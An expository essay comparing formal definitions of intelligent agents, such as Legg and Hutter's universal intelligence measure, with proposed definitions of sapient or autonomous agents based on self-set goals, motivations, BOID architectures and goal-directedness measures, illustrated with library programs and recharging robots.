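# Formal definitions of sapient artificial agents and how they differ from definitions of intelligent ones

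## What "sapient" and "intelligent" mean, and what a definition has to do

In artificial intelligence, an intelligent agent is a system that perceives an environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Chess programs, warehouse robots and chatbots that book flights all fit this description. It makes no difference who chose the goals. Since 2003 a few researchers have argued that some agents could have a further property, sapience, and have tried to define it precisely enough for an engineer to build it or check for it. They disagree about what it is. Some define it by the goals an agent sets itself, some by how an agent learns its own beliefs and rules, and others by sound judgement, responsiveness to reasons or the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

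Two imaginary programs show why intelligence might not be the only thing worth defining. A town library and a university library each run a program that finds and repairs faulty catalogue records, and both programs do this equally quickly and accurately. The town librarians gave their program the goal of keeping the share of faulty records below one per cent. The university librarians gave theirs access to the search logs and a standing preference for readers finding what they look for, but never mentioned faulty records. The program worked out from the logs that faulty records were the main obstacle and adopted repairing them as a goal.

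The programs score the same if we count only repaired records. But if the readers all moved to a different catalogue, the town program would keep repairing the old one, while the university program would presumably stop. Several of the proposed definitions base sapience on a difference of this kind. A sceptic will reply that the university librarians wrote the preference that the goal came from, so the program's "own" goal is indirectly theirs. That is a reasonable worry, and a definition can't answer it just by calling the goal the program's "own".

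### The intelligent agent

A widely used account of agents comes from Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field. They admitted that nobody had produced a definition that everyone accepted, and offered a "weak" notion that they thought few would dispute. An agent in this sense is a piece of hardware or, more usually, software with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
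- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it also takes the initiative, in behaviour directed at a goal.

Both library programs qualify, provided that they can exchange messages with other systems. Autonomy concerns how the work gets done. The town program is autonomous because it repairs records without supervision, even though it had no part in choosing the goal. Pro-activeness doesn't separate the programs either, since an agent can show any amount of initiative in pursuing somebody else's goal. Among the further attributes that researchers sometimes add, Wooldridge and Jennings list "benevolence", the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and so always try to do what others ask of them. A benevolent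 agent takes its goals from others by design, and researchers in 1995 still considered it an agent.

AI researchers also commonly use a stronger notion, in which an agent has the four properties and its designers describe or build it using concepts that ordinarily apply to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Such a system is usually called a cognitive agent. It is closer to what people mean by sapience, but it may form all its beliefs and intentions to serve a goal that a user has just given it.

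### Intelligence as a number

The measure in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) is the obvious formal baseline. They went through definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and summarized what these had in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

To turn this into mathematics they needed a way to inform any agent whatever of its goal. If the designers build the goal in, each agent has only one. Explaining the goal takes language, which is too much to expect of a dog or of an arbitrary machine. Legg and Hutter therefore did what animal trainers do. Along with each observation the environment sends a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. The measure is then

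$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where

- $\pi$ is the agent, which is nothing more than a rule that gives the probability of each next action from the whole history of observations, rewards and actions;
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule of the same sort that gives the probability of each next observation and reward;
- $E$ is the set of all environments that have a computable rule and never pay out more than 1 in total;
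- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment;
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer;
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum, which halves with every extra bit;
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

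There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, though a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

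To see how the sum behaves, suppose that $E$ held only two environments, in both of which the agent presses "up" or "down" once per turn. In the alternation world, adapted from one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a press earns a reward if it differs from the previous press, while in the repetition world it earns one if it matches. The first possible reward is worth 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, so a perfect run adds up to 1. Suppose also that the shortest program for the alternation world is 2 bits long and the shortest for the repetition world is 3 bits (real programs would be much longer). The weights are then 1/4 and 1/8.

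| Agent | Reward in the alternation world | Reward in the repetition world | $\Upsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| always alternates | 1 | 0 | 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.25 |
| presses at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/2 = 0.1875 |
| alternates first, switches if unpaid | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/2 = 0.3125 |
| repeats first, switches if unpaid | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.25 |

In these two worlds, no agent could score higher than the one that starts by alternating and can switch. The agent that starts by repeating learns just as fast but scores the same as the agent that learns nothing, because its first choice suits the more complex world. Over the full set of computable environments, the best possible agent is a theoretical construction called AIXI.

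Swapping the two weights reverses the ranking of the two learners. The full definition has the same sensitivity. Legg and Hutter concede that a different reference computer can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the formula's appeal to Occam's razor. Another objection is that the formula omits limits on the agent. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares it with a rival definition from the AI researcher Pei Wang, for whom intelligence is the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter had already considered definitions with such limits and called the addition superfluous or wrong. They argued that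 a rat with human learning ability would not be more intelligent than a human just because it managed with a smaller brain.

For sapience, the important omission is that the formula has no term for where the reward comes from. The alternation world and the repetition world have the same buttons and differ only in what they reward, so everything one would ordinarily call the agent's goal belongs to the environment. An agent may set itself intermediate goals, as a chess player decides to win a rook, but these all serve the reward.

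Legg and Hutter acknowledge that reward in humans seems to be internal, like the pain of touching something hot, so perhaps it should be part of the agent. But they say that if the agent had complete control over its rewards, the framework would become "meaningless", because a perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward forever. They sketch a more accurate arrangement, in which a separate goal system rewards the agent according to the state of the environment, and then treat that system as part of the environment because this is simpler. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-authored, still defines an environment as a set of dynamics plus a reward function.

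The measure therefore puts agents that set their own goals at a disadvantage. Other things equal, an agent loses points whenever it drops the rewarded goal for one it prefers. An agent that judged the button game to be a waste of time and did something else would score zero.

### Three senses of "sapience"

"Sapient" comes from the Latin for being wise, and wisdom is the first thing authors have meant by it. In *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), intelligence means accepting a goal and optimising within it, while wisdom means questioning whether the goal deserves to be optimised at all. The town library's program is intelligent when it repairs records quickly. It would show some wisdom if it noticed that its repairs were wiping out old shelfmarks that historians rely on, and stopped to ask whether it should continue. The two ideas have never been very clearly separated, though. Alfred Binet, who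 devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, named judgement, or good sense, as the fundamental faculty in intelligence, and Legg and Hutter include his definition among those that their own generalises.

Philosophers also use "sapience" for the ability to use concepts and reasons. A smoke alarm only responds to smoke, but a person who shouts that the kitchen is on fire is applying a concept. She commits herself to saying that something is burning and that everyone should leave, and she must withdraw the claim if the smoke came from toast. Someone who can follow these connections, and can give and accept reasons for and against the claim, is sapient in this sense even if her judgement is terrible, though she could not be sapient in the sense that means wise.

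The broadest use covers the higher capacities of a person. To explain what might give a machine moral status, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, equate sapience with personhood and describe it roughly as a set of capacities that go with higher intelligence, "such as self-awareness and being a reason-responsive agent". *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) gives a more exacting list, taking from the political philosopher John Rawls the two "moral powers" of a person, the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. Since Bostrom and Yudkowsky's set includes responsiveness to reasons, this use of the word partly includes the previous one, which is a good reason to ask which sense the author of any definition had in mind.

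Sentience is different from sapience under all three. It is the capacity for felt experience, such as pain, though many authors, including Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, reserve the word for experience that feels good or bad. A mouse can suffer without ever considering whether its goals are worth having, and a baby feels hunger long before it can give a reason for anything. Conversely, a program that reliably talked its users out of foolish plans would have at least the outward function of wisdom, whether or not it felt anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither of the moral powers of a person requires sentience, so a system that feels nothing could in principle have both, though they don't think current systems have them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the capacity to monitor one's own thinking can also in principle exist without sentience, and that most animals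 are plausibly sentient even though they do poorly at it.

*Engineering Sentience* (Demin, Webb and colleagues, 2025) proposes a functional definition of sentience, on which certain sensory signals must be both persistent and qualitative. Whether this definition captures feeling is open to argument, but it does mean that sapience and sentience are different properties, and that the difference isn't simply that engineers can define one and not the other.

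### Four things that go by the name of a formal definition

A numerical measure assigns each agent a number, as $\Upsilon$ does. A logical specification instead states conditions, in a formal language, that an agent's beliefs, goals and actions must satisfy. Wooldridge and Jennings call this an agent theory. For the university library's program, one condition might be that every goal follows from a standing preference together with the program's beliefs. Such conditions are hard to write in ordinary logic, which lets one swap two names for the same thing, because a swap inside a statement about belief can make a true statement false. Wooldridge and Jennings give the example of Janine, who believes that Cronos is the father of Zeus. Zeus is Jupiter, but it doesn't follow that Janine believes that Cronos is the father of Jupiter. A specification of beliefs and goals therefore needs a richer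 logic.

A description of an architecture names the parts of a system and how they connect. Wooldridge and Jennings treat this as the step from specification to implementation, where someone has to say how to build a system that satisfies the conditions. The last kind of definition is a list of capabilities, like Bostrom and Yudkowsky's, which is formal only in a loose sense. Such a list is easy to apply, but it rarely specifies how much of each capability an agent needs, or whether having four out of five is enough.

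The choice among these matters because each depends on different facts about the agent. Legg and Hutter deliberately ignore the agent's internals. A gigantic table of ready-made answers would get the same score as a clever algorithm if it performed as well, and they say they do not care. Such a measure, applied to work on the catalogue, cannot distinguish the two library programs. An architectural description can identify the component that generates goals in the university program, but a designer could satisfy it just by labelling a component "motivation". Logical specifications avoid that problem but leave open whether any real program satisfies them.

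### Three tests for a definition of sapience

Legg and Hutter compared definitions and tests of intelligence on a dozen properties, including validity, generality and practicality. A shorter list is enough for sapience, and this reference uses three criteria of its own. A definition should exclude some intelligent agents, allow evidence to decide whether an agent meets it, and describe more than a higher degree of intelligence. The proposed definitions were not written to meet these criteria.

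A definition of "sapient" can easily fail to exclude any intelligent agents. Suppose that a sapient agent is any system that we can consistently describe as having beliefs and desires. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who notes that we can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. A definition broad enough to include the switch includes every intelligent agent. Wooldridge and Jennings tighten the condition, so that an agent is a system whose *simplest* consistent description requires such terms. This excludes the switch but still includes any program too complicated to explain in mechanical terms, and many intelligent agents are that complicated.

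Suppose that a sapient agent is one that truly understands its goals, where understanding has no observable effect. This definition excludes many agents in principle, but nobody can ever find out which. Legg and Hutter make the same complaint about the philosopher John Searle's argument that a machine could behave perfectly and understand nothing. They say it isn't clear how even to define understanding if it has no measurable effect. Evidence can include more than behaviour, though. The source code and the librarians' records would show where each library program got its goal. A definition can also be useful even if nobody can calculate it exactly. $\Upsilon$ is incomputable because no procedure computes $K$ for every environment, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test less than straightforward.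 But one can still run an agent in a large sample of environments and learn something about its score.

A definition can meet both of these requirements and still describe the wrong property. Suppose we define a sapient agent as one whose $\Upsilon$ exceeds some high threshold. Most agents fall short, and testing can give a fair idea of which ones do, but the definition only picks out very intelligent agents. The word "superintelligence" likewise refers to a high degree of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues place human-level AI and superintelligence on one continuum of intelligence and see no need for a precise boundary between them.

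The hard cases are definitions that seem to name something other than intelligence but may not. *Architectural Wisdom* uses the term "intelligence-completeness thesis" for the view that wisdom is intelligence with more computing power and better data. Legg and Hutter's reply to questions about consciousness, creativity and free will can strengthen this view. If a quality improves performance in some well-defined environment, their measure of intelligence, $\Upsilon$, already includes it, and if it never does, it is irrelevant to the aim of building powerful machines. If we apply the same argument to sapience, there seems to be nothing left to define.

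The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a quality can contribute to a total without being the total. Stamina contributes to a decathlon score, for example, but an athlete without it might match that score by jumping further. Similarly, two agents could have equal $\Upsilon$ and differ in whether they ever question a goal. *Architectural Wisdom* argues for the separation on this ground, while conceding that the boundary is not sharp. The most convincing way to pass the third test would be to produce two agents, a highly intelligent one that lacks the property and a less intelligent one that has it. The learner in the button game that scores 0.3125 and never asks whether the game is worth playing is an example of the first. The second is harder to produce, because an agent that declines the game scores zero, as does one with a broken button, and a definition of sapience has to distinguish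 between them.

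## Definitions by autonomy and self-set goals, from 1995

By 1995 computer scientists were trying to define formally the difference between a program that works out its own goal, like the university library's, and one that gets its goal from the librarians, like the town library's. They called this difference autonomy, or sometimes agency, and most of them didn't use the word "sapience". Their definitions are still relevant to sapience because Van Otterlo and colleagues, who later proposed a formal definition of sapient agents, cite research of this kind, and one of them, Mehdi Dastani, had co-written some of it.

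This research uses "autonomy" to mean either independence from others or the ability to generate one's own goals, a distinction Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe draw in *Autonomy*. Independence comes in degrees, and a user can adjust it, for instance by letting a trading program make small purchases alone but not large ones. They treat goal generation as all or nothing, setting aside the possibility of degrees, and an agent can have it while depending on others. For example, a researcher may decide for herself to write a paper that she can't finish without co-authors.

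### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

Luck and d'Inverno (1995) gave the best-known formal account of the second meaning in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*. They wrote it in Z, a language based on set theory that software engineers use to specify programs, because they wanted definitions precise enough to build from.

The definitions start with two primitives, actions and attributes. An action is a discrete event that changes the state of the environment, and an attribute is a perceivable feature of the world. An object is any entity with a set of actions and a set of attributes. The term "action" is broad here, since a coffee cup's actions include holding liquid and supporting things. A robot without a power supply is also an object, although it can do little except hold things down with its weight.

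Luck and d'Inverno define a goal as a state of affairs to bring about, which they represent as a set of attributes. An agent is an object with at least one goal, and the goal may belong to somebody else. A cup becomes an agent when a person fills it with coffee, because it then serves that person's purpose. They mean only that there is a goal and the cup satisfies it, not that the cup wants anything. They add that observers can disagree about whether an object is an agent. A waiter who thinks a customer is still drinking from a half-full cup of lemon tea will leave it alone. Otherwise he sees only an object and clears it away.

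Agents are everywhere under this definition, but many get their goals from other agents. The cup gets its goal from the coffee drinker, and a riveting robot from the factory. If every agent got its goals this way, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own. Luck and d'Inverno say that they do so from motivations. A motivation is any desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate and adopt goals, and that affects how it then reasons or behaves to satisfy them. Their example is greed, which doesn't describe a state of the world but can give rise to a goal that does, such as robbing a bank.

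| Entity | What it must have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| object | actions and attributes | an empty cup that nobody is using |
| agent | the same, and at least one goal | the cup while it holds someone's coffee |
| autonomous agent | the same, and at least one motivation | the person drinking the coffee |

The framework also covers how agents choose what to do. An ordinary agent has a function that takes its goals, what it currently perceives and the state of the environment, and returns a set of actions. An autonomous agent has a larger function that takes its motivations as well. Luck and d'Inverno connect the two in one line:

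$$\text{agentactions} = \text{autoactions}(\text{motivations})$$

If we hold an autonomous agent's motivations fixed, its action function is that of an ordinary agent. Luck and d'Inverno conclude that we can regard an autonomous agent as a non-autonomous one that is continually re-created as its motivations and goals change. The equation also implies, though they don't discuss it, that for any autonomous agent with fixed motivations, one can specify a non-autonomous agent that does exactly the same things.

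Luck and d'Inverno's main example of an artificial autonomous agent is a robot on a car production line with three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres), hunger (keeping up its power) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). Normally the robot generates goals of fitting tyres. When its power runs low, it may replace these with the goal of recharging, and when it is about to overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing. Luck and d'Inverno call the robot autonomous because it generates its own goals in response to its environment, without anyone imposing them. They regard most programs as agents but not autonomous ones, because programmers can change a program's goals but the program has no motivations from which to generate new ones.

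The 1995 framework left open how a motivation produces a goal, and Luck and colleagues later sketched a simple mechanism. They represent each motivation by its kind, a number for its current strength, and a true-or-false value for whether that strength is fixed. Hunger, for example, would grow while the agent goes without food and shrink when it eats. The agent either acts only on motivations that exceed some threshold or acts on the strongest one. It then searches a store of known goals for those that would best satisfy its motivations, leaving out any that it already has or that conflict with the goals it is pursuing.

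That store is awkward for a theory of self-set goals. If the designer filled it, the robot generates a goal only in the sense that it picks one from the designer's list. It may pick well, but all of its options came from the designer.

### An agenda of one's own

In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996), Franklin and Graesser set out to distinguish agents from ordinary software. They defined an autonomous agent as a system within and part of an environment that senses the environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", so as to affect what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally affect its next input, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. A spell checker that runs only on request fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as the user types might qualify.

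Franklin and Graesser acknowledge that a thermostat also qualifies as an autonomous agent, because it senses the temperature, acts on it and thereby changes what it senses next. They put people, with their many senses and conflicting drives, at the high end of the category and the thermostat at the low end. To narrow the category, they suggest adding properties such as the ability to learn, communicate or move between machines. They also outline a taxonomy that divides autonomous agents into biological, robotic and computational ones. Computational agents divide into artificial life and software agents, and software agents into task-specific agents, entertainment agents and viruses.

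What makes an agenda an agent's own is less clear. Franklin and Graesser count both evolved drives and goals that another agent designed in, so the town library's program would have its own agenda because it keeps working towards the goal that the librarians gave it. Their extreme example is an agent whose only drive is to do whatever George tells it, so it consults and obeys him because of its own drive. They place this agent on the fuzzy boundary of their definition but still call it autonomous. The word "own" therefore excludes little, since even an agent that only obeys can qualify.

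Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin (2024), in *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents*, classify agents by seven criteria: cognition, movement, interaction, autonomy, learning, cooperation and the type of algorithm they use. They divide agents by autonomy into controlled, dependent and autonomous, with controlled agents the most dependent. Autonomy in this sense is much closer to independence than to goal generation. They also describe today's autonomous agents as AI programs that generate, carry out and prioritise tasks in a continuous loop to reach a defined goal. Such a program may generate all its own tasks without choosing the goal they serve. Learning is a separate criterion, so an agent could be fully autonomous without learning, or could learn constantly while under someone else's control.

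### Generating goals from conflicting attitudes

An agent with several motivations needs a way to settle conflicts between those motivations. One of the more detailed proposals is BOID, whose four components are beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. *The BOID Architecture*, by Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, introduced it with feedback loops that let an agent consider all the effects of its actions before committing to them. BOID extends the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which an agent commits to plans based on its beliefs and desires.

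*Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) presents a version of the architecture in which one part generates goals from observations and another plans how to achieve them. Each of the four components in the first part consists of if-then rules. For example, a belief component might contain the rule that if it rains, the streets are wet. The feedback connections return the conclusions reached so far to the components, where they may trigger further rules, and the final output is a set of goals.

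Suppose that the university library's program worked in this way, and that it has just observed that it is term time and that many records are faulty. It has no earlier intentions that bear on the matter, and three of its rules apply:

- a belief: if it is term time, readers are searching the catalogue;
- an obligation: if readers are searching the catalogue, it must stay online;
- a desire: if many records are faulty, take the catalogue offline and repair them.

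The belief rule fires first and adds that readers are searching. The obligation then requires keeping the catalogue online, but the desire is to take it offline, and the program can't have both as goals. BOID resolves the conflict by ranking the components. Given the same rules and observations, an agent that ranks obligations above desires is "social" and adopts the goal of keeping the catalogue online, while one that ranks desires above obligations is "selfish" and adopts the goal of taking it offline.

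In a realistic agent, beliefs take priority over the other components, since otherwise the agent could treat something as true because it wished it were. The other three components can be ordered in six ways, and the orders that put intentions first produce "stable" agents, which stick to what they have already decided. Dastani and van der Torre, in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, likewise classify agents by the order in which their components produce output. These orderings formally define something like an agent's character, which goes well beyond adding a component labeled "motivation".

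BOID also avoids inferring, as a simpler system could, that an agent wants everything it expects to follow from getting what it wants. Someone may want to go to the dentist and believe that it will hurt without wanting the pain. Broersen and colleagues therefore don't require a component that outputs desires to include all the agent's beliefs in its output. A designer can still write both the rules for a BOID agent's desires and their ranking. The architecture specifies how an agent can get from desires to goals, and it would work the same way whoever supplied the desires.

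### Agents that invent goals and learn to reach them

Machine-learning researchers took up self-set goals under the name "autotelic" agents, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". An autotelic agent invents its own goals and learns to achieve them. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair:

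$$g = (z_g, R_g)$$

Here $z_g$ is a compact code that identifies the goal for the agent, such as a target position, an image or a sentence, and $R_g$ is a reward function that measures how well the agent is achieving it. In Luck and d'Inverno's framework a goal is a state of affairs to bring about, while a reward function can also express goals such as moving as fast as possible or staying away from walls.

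This is an important departure from Legg and Hutter's measure, where the reward arrives from the environment. An autotelic agent carries its reward functions inside it and chooses which one to use. A typical version learns in a loop:

1. It observes its surroundings and picks a goal from those it can currently represent.
2. It acts, using a single policy that takes both the situation and the goal's code as input.
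3. It uses the goal's own function to score what happened.
4. It updates the policy, often also treating a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at whatever it did achieve.
5. It adjusts which goals it will pick in future, and in some systems also learns new ways to represent goals.

Many of these agents choose goals by learning progress, so nobody has to set a curriculum for them. For instance, suppose that over the past day an agent's success rate stayed at 95 per cent for pushing a ball, rose from 40 to 60 per cent for opening a drawer, and stayed at zero for catching a fly. The agent will practise opening the drawer, because it is improving at that task, while it has little left to learn about pushing the ball and can't yet make progress on catching the fly.

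Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested a related agent in *Voyager*, which used the language model GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things. GPT-4 proposed each task based on the agent's surroundings, possessions and record of completed and failed tasks. It then wrote code for the task, revised the code if it failed, and stored working code in a library of skills. The agent found 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. When the researchers replaced its choice of tasks with a random sequence, it found 93 per cent fewer items.

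Choosing goals well greatly increased how much the agent discovered. But the researchers' prompt gave GPT-4 the overarching aim of finding as many diverse things as possible, and all of the agent's goals served that aim. Learning progress has the same role in the drawer example. The agent picks the drawer by itself, but its designers decided that it should prefer whatever it is getting better at. Autotelic agents are largely not limited to a fixed set of goals, especially when they can represent new ones, but they still have a standing preference that someone else chose.

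### Two robots that recharge

A simplified version of Luck and d'Inverno's robot shows how hard it would be to detect a self-set goal. This "hungry robot" has two motivations, achievement and hunger. Achievement has a fixed strength of 0.6, and hunger equals 1 minus the battery charge, so a robot with a quarter of its charge left has a hunger of 0.75. The stronger motivation controls the robot, and ties go to achievement. A "scheduled robot" on the same production line has no motivations but follows a rule from its programmer: "If the charge is below 40 per cent, adopt the goal of recharging; otherwise, adopt that of fitting tyres."

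| Charge | Hunger | Achievement | Hungry robot | Scheduled robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.6 | fits tyres | fits tyres |
| 45% | 0.55 | 0.6 | fits tyres | fits tyres |
| 35% | 0.65 | 0.6 | recharges | recharges |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.6 | recharges | recharges |

The robots behave identically at every level of charge, so watching them would not reveal which one has motivations. (To keep the example simple, both return to work as soon as they reach 40 per cent.) This follows from Luck and d'Inverno's own equation, because the motivations in the example change only with the battery's charge, which is part of the state of the world that both robots respond to.

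*Agency from a causal perspective* describes goal-directed systems as ones whose behaviour depends on its consequences. For example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green, and he probably wouldn't bother if the grass didn't need water. Experimenters could test the robots for this kind of dependence, rather than only watching them, by disconnecting the charging point. If a robot learns that the point no longer works and stops going there, it was presumably going there to charge. This would distinguish a robot with a goal from one that merely drives to a certain spot when a light comes on. It wouldn't show where the goal came from, because a robot programmed to want to recharge would have just as much reason to stop.

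Engineers with access to the software could change the strengths. If they raised achievement to 0.8 for a rush order, the hungry robot would keep working until its charge fell below 20 per cent, while the scheduled robot would still stop at 40. The robots do work differently, but the programmer could add a second rule for rush orders, and another for each later test. The definition also lets someone describe the scheduled robot's rules as a preference for having enough charge, in which case it has a motivation too. For such tests to show whether a robot has a motivation, the definition would need to specify what a mechanism must do to count as one, for example that a single change to it must alter the robot's goals across many different situations.

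### Measuring goal-directedness

A numerical measure might seem to be the way out. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The idea is that a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps us predict what it does. In the simple case where the system chooses from the same list of actions at every step, the measure is

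$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \log_2 \frac{\pi_{\beta}(a_t \mid s_t)}{1/|A|}\right]$$

where

- $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, and $a_t$ is the action it takes in situation $s_t$ at step $t$;
- $U$ is the goal under test, in the form of a utility function that scores outcomes;
- $\pi_{\beta}$ is the behaviour we would predict from something that pursues $U$ with strength $\beta$ and is otherwise as random as possible;
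- $|A|$ is the number of actions, so that $1/|A|$ is the chance of guessing an action correctly with no theory at all;
- $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over what the system actually does.

Take a robot with a low battery that can either recharge or keep working, and assume that its goal is to have power. If it recharges on 90 per cent of such occasions, the best prediction available from that assumption is also 90 per cent, and the score is

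$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

A robot that always recharged would score 1 bit, and one that recharged half the time would score 0, because assuming it had that goal would predict its behavior no better than a coin toss. When researchers don't know the goal, they can search through a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score.

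The hungry robot and the scheduled robot get the same score for any goal, because the formula uses only their behaviour. The measure also doesn't reliably distinguish a final goal from a means. If the robot can affect how many tyres it fits only by keeping its battery charged, a suitable goal about the battery will predict its behaviour at least as well as a goal about tyres. MacDermott and colleagues designed the measure to assess whether a system pursues a goal, not whose goal it is, so this isn't a fault in the measure.

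In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) tested goal-directedness in a somewhat different sense, namely how far a model uses its abilities towards a goal it is given. A model may perform poorly on a task because it lacks the necessary skills or because it doesn't fully use them. To separate these explanations, the researchers used subtasks to estimate each model's relevant abilities, then checked whether it used them fully in larger tasks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. Most of the models they tested, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed, and prompts meant to motivate them had only a moderate effect. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its performance.

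*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) examines whether agents keep a goal over time. Each agent received a goal at the start and then faced pressure from competing objectives. The best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in the hardest setting, but all of the models drifted to some extent. Drift went along with a growing tendency to copy patterns in the preceding text, so it does not by itself show that an agent has begun to set its own goals.

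In both experiments, the researchers supplied the goals. Even a model with a perfect score would resemble the town library's program, reliably pursuing goals it was given. To test for self-set goals, researchers would have to leave the goal open, see what the agent adopts, and trace where that goal came from. Tracing it requires evidence from training data, prompts and internal mechanisms, as well as a transcript of what the agent did.

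### Where the agent ends

Saying that a goal comes from within an agent assumes that we know where the agent ends. If the factory moved the hungry robot's motivations to a server in the basement, which sent the robot a goal by radio every minute, the robot would still fit the same tyres to the same cars. But its goals would now come from outside the robot, so it would be autonomous only if we counted the server as part of the agent.

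In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that one can only measure a system's agency relative to a frame of reference. They examine properties that earlier authors considered essential to agency and argue that each depends on the frame. They draw on an account by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin also quote. On that account, an agent must define its own individuality, be the active source of what it does, and regulate its activity by norms. The robot and its server illustrate the difficulty with the first two requirements. The third requires a way to decide which norms count, because otherwise an observer can interpret almost any behaviour as conforming to some norm, even that of a rock that "aims" to stay where it is.

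This conflicts with Luck and d'Inverno, who insist that autonomy is absolute, so that an entity either has it or doesn't. They already let agency depend on who is judging, since their waiter and their tea drinker can disagree about whether a cup is an agent. They thought that motivations would settle such disagreements, but the example of the server in the basement suggests that they don't.

Autonomy can still be a useful concept even if it depends on a frame of reference. Speed does too, and people still measure and regulate it. A definition of autonomy should therefore specify how to draw the system's boundary, perhaps around the parts that designers install and replace together. Two people who disagree about an agent's autonomy should first check that they mean the same system.

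### Who set the motivations?

Even with an agreed boundary, the sceptic's worry that the university library's program got its goal from the librarians also applies to the hungry robot. The factory's engineers gave the robot its hunger, and they chose 0.6 as the strength of achievement because they wanted tyres on cars. Calling the resulting goals the robot's own seems only to move the designer's decision one step earlier. Luck and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that designers can choose motivations that constrain and guide an agent from the inside.

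The objection confuses two regresses. Luck and d'Inverno were worried that if every agent adopts its goals from another agent, no goal could ever originate. Motivations solve that problem, because a motivation isn't a goal and an agent can generate goals from it without having adopted it from anyone. The sceptic is asking instead what caused the motivation. Motivations can't stop that regress of causes, and it is doubtful whether anything could.

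The usual reply is that people's motivations also come from outside them. Franklin and Graesser say that drives evolve in biological agents and that designers build them into artificial ones. The abstract of *Cognitive agents architecture and theory (CAAT)* similarly attributes agents' agendas either to a maker or programmer or to evolution and the influence of culture. Nobody chooses to have the capacity for hunger, for example. If a motivation from outside can't produce a self-set goal, then no human has ever set one, which is a much broader conclusion than the sceptic wanted.

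A sceptic can answer that evolution had no plans for us, whereas the engineers had plans for the robot. They chose its motivations for the goals they would produce, and they'll change those motivations if the robot stops fitting tyres. This is a better objection, but intention alone doesn't seem to settle the matter either. Some farmers have raised a son from infancy to love the land so that he would take over the farm. If he takes it over at thirty, after considering other lives, we would normally call the decision his, even though his parents planned it. We would be less sure if he were unable to consider anything else.

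I suspect that most people's intuitions about the robot follow that last distinction. The hungry robot can act on its hunger, but it can't ask whether its hunger is reasonable or decide to care less about tyres. Luck and d'Inverno allow motivations to change in response to the environment, but their framework has no step in which the agent evaluates them. The philosopher Aaron Sloman's theory of motives, which Luck and colleagues discuss, goes a little further by including second-order motives that generate new motives or settle conflicts between existing ones. A designer could write those too. But an agent that could revise its motivations for reasons would have an ability that the hungry robot lacks, and this ability would be closer to judgement than to simply having motivations.

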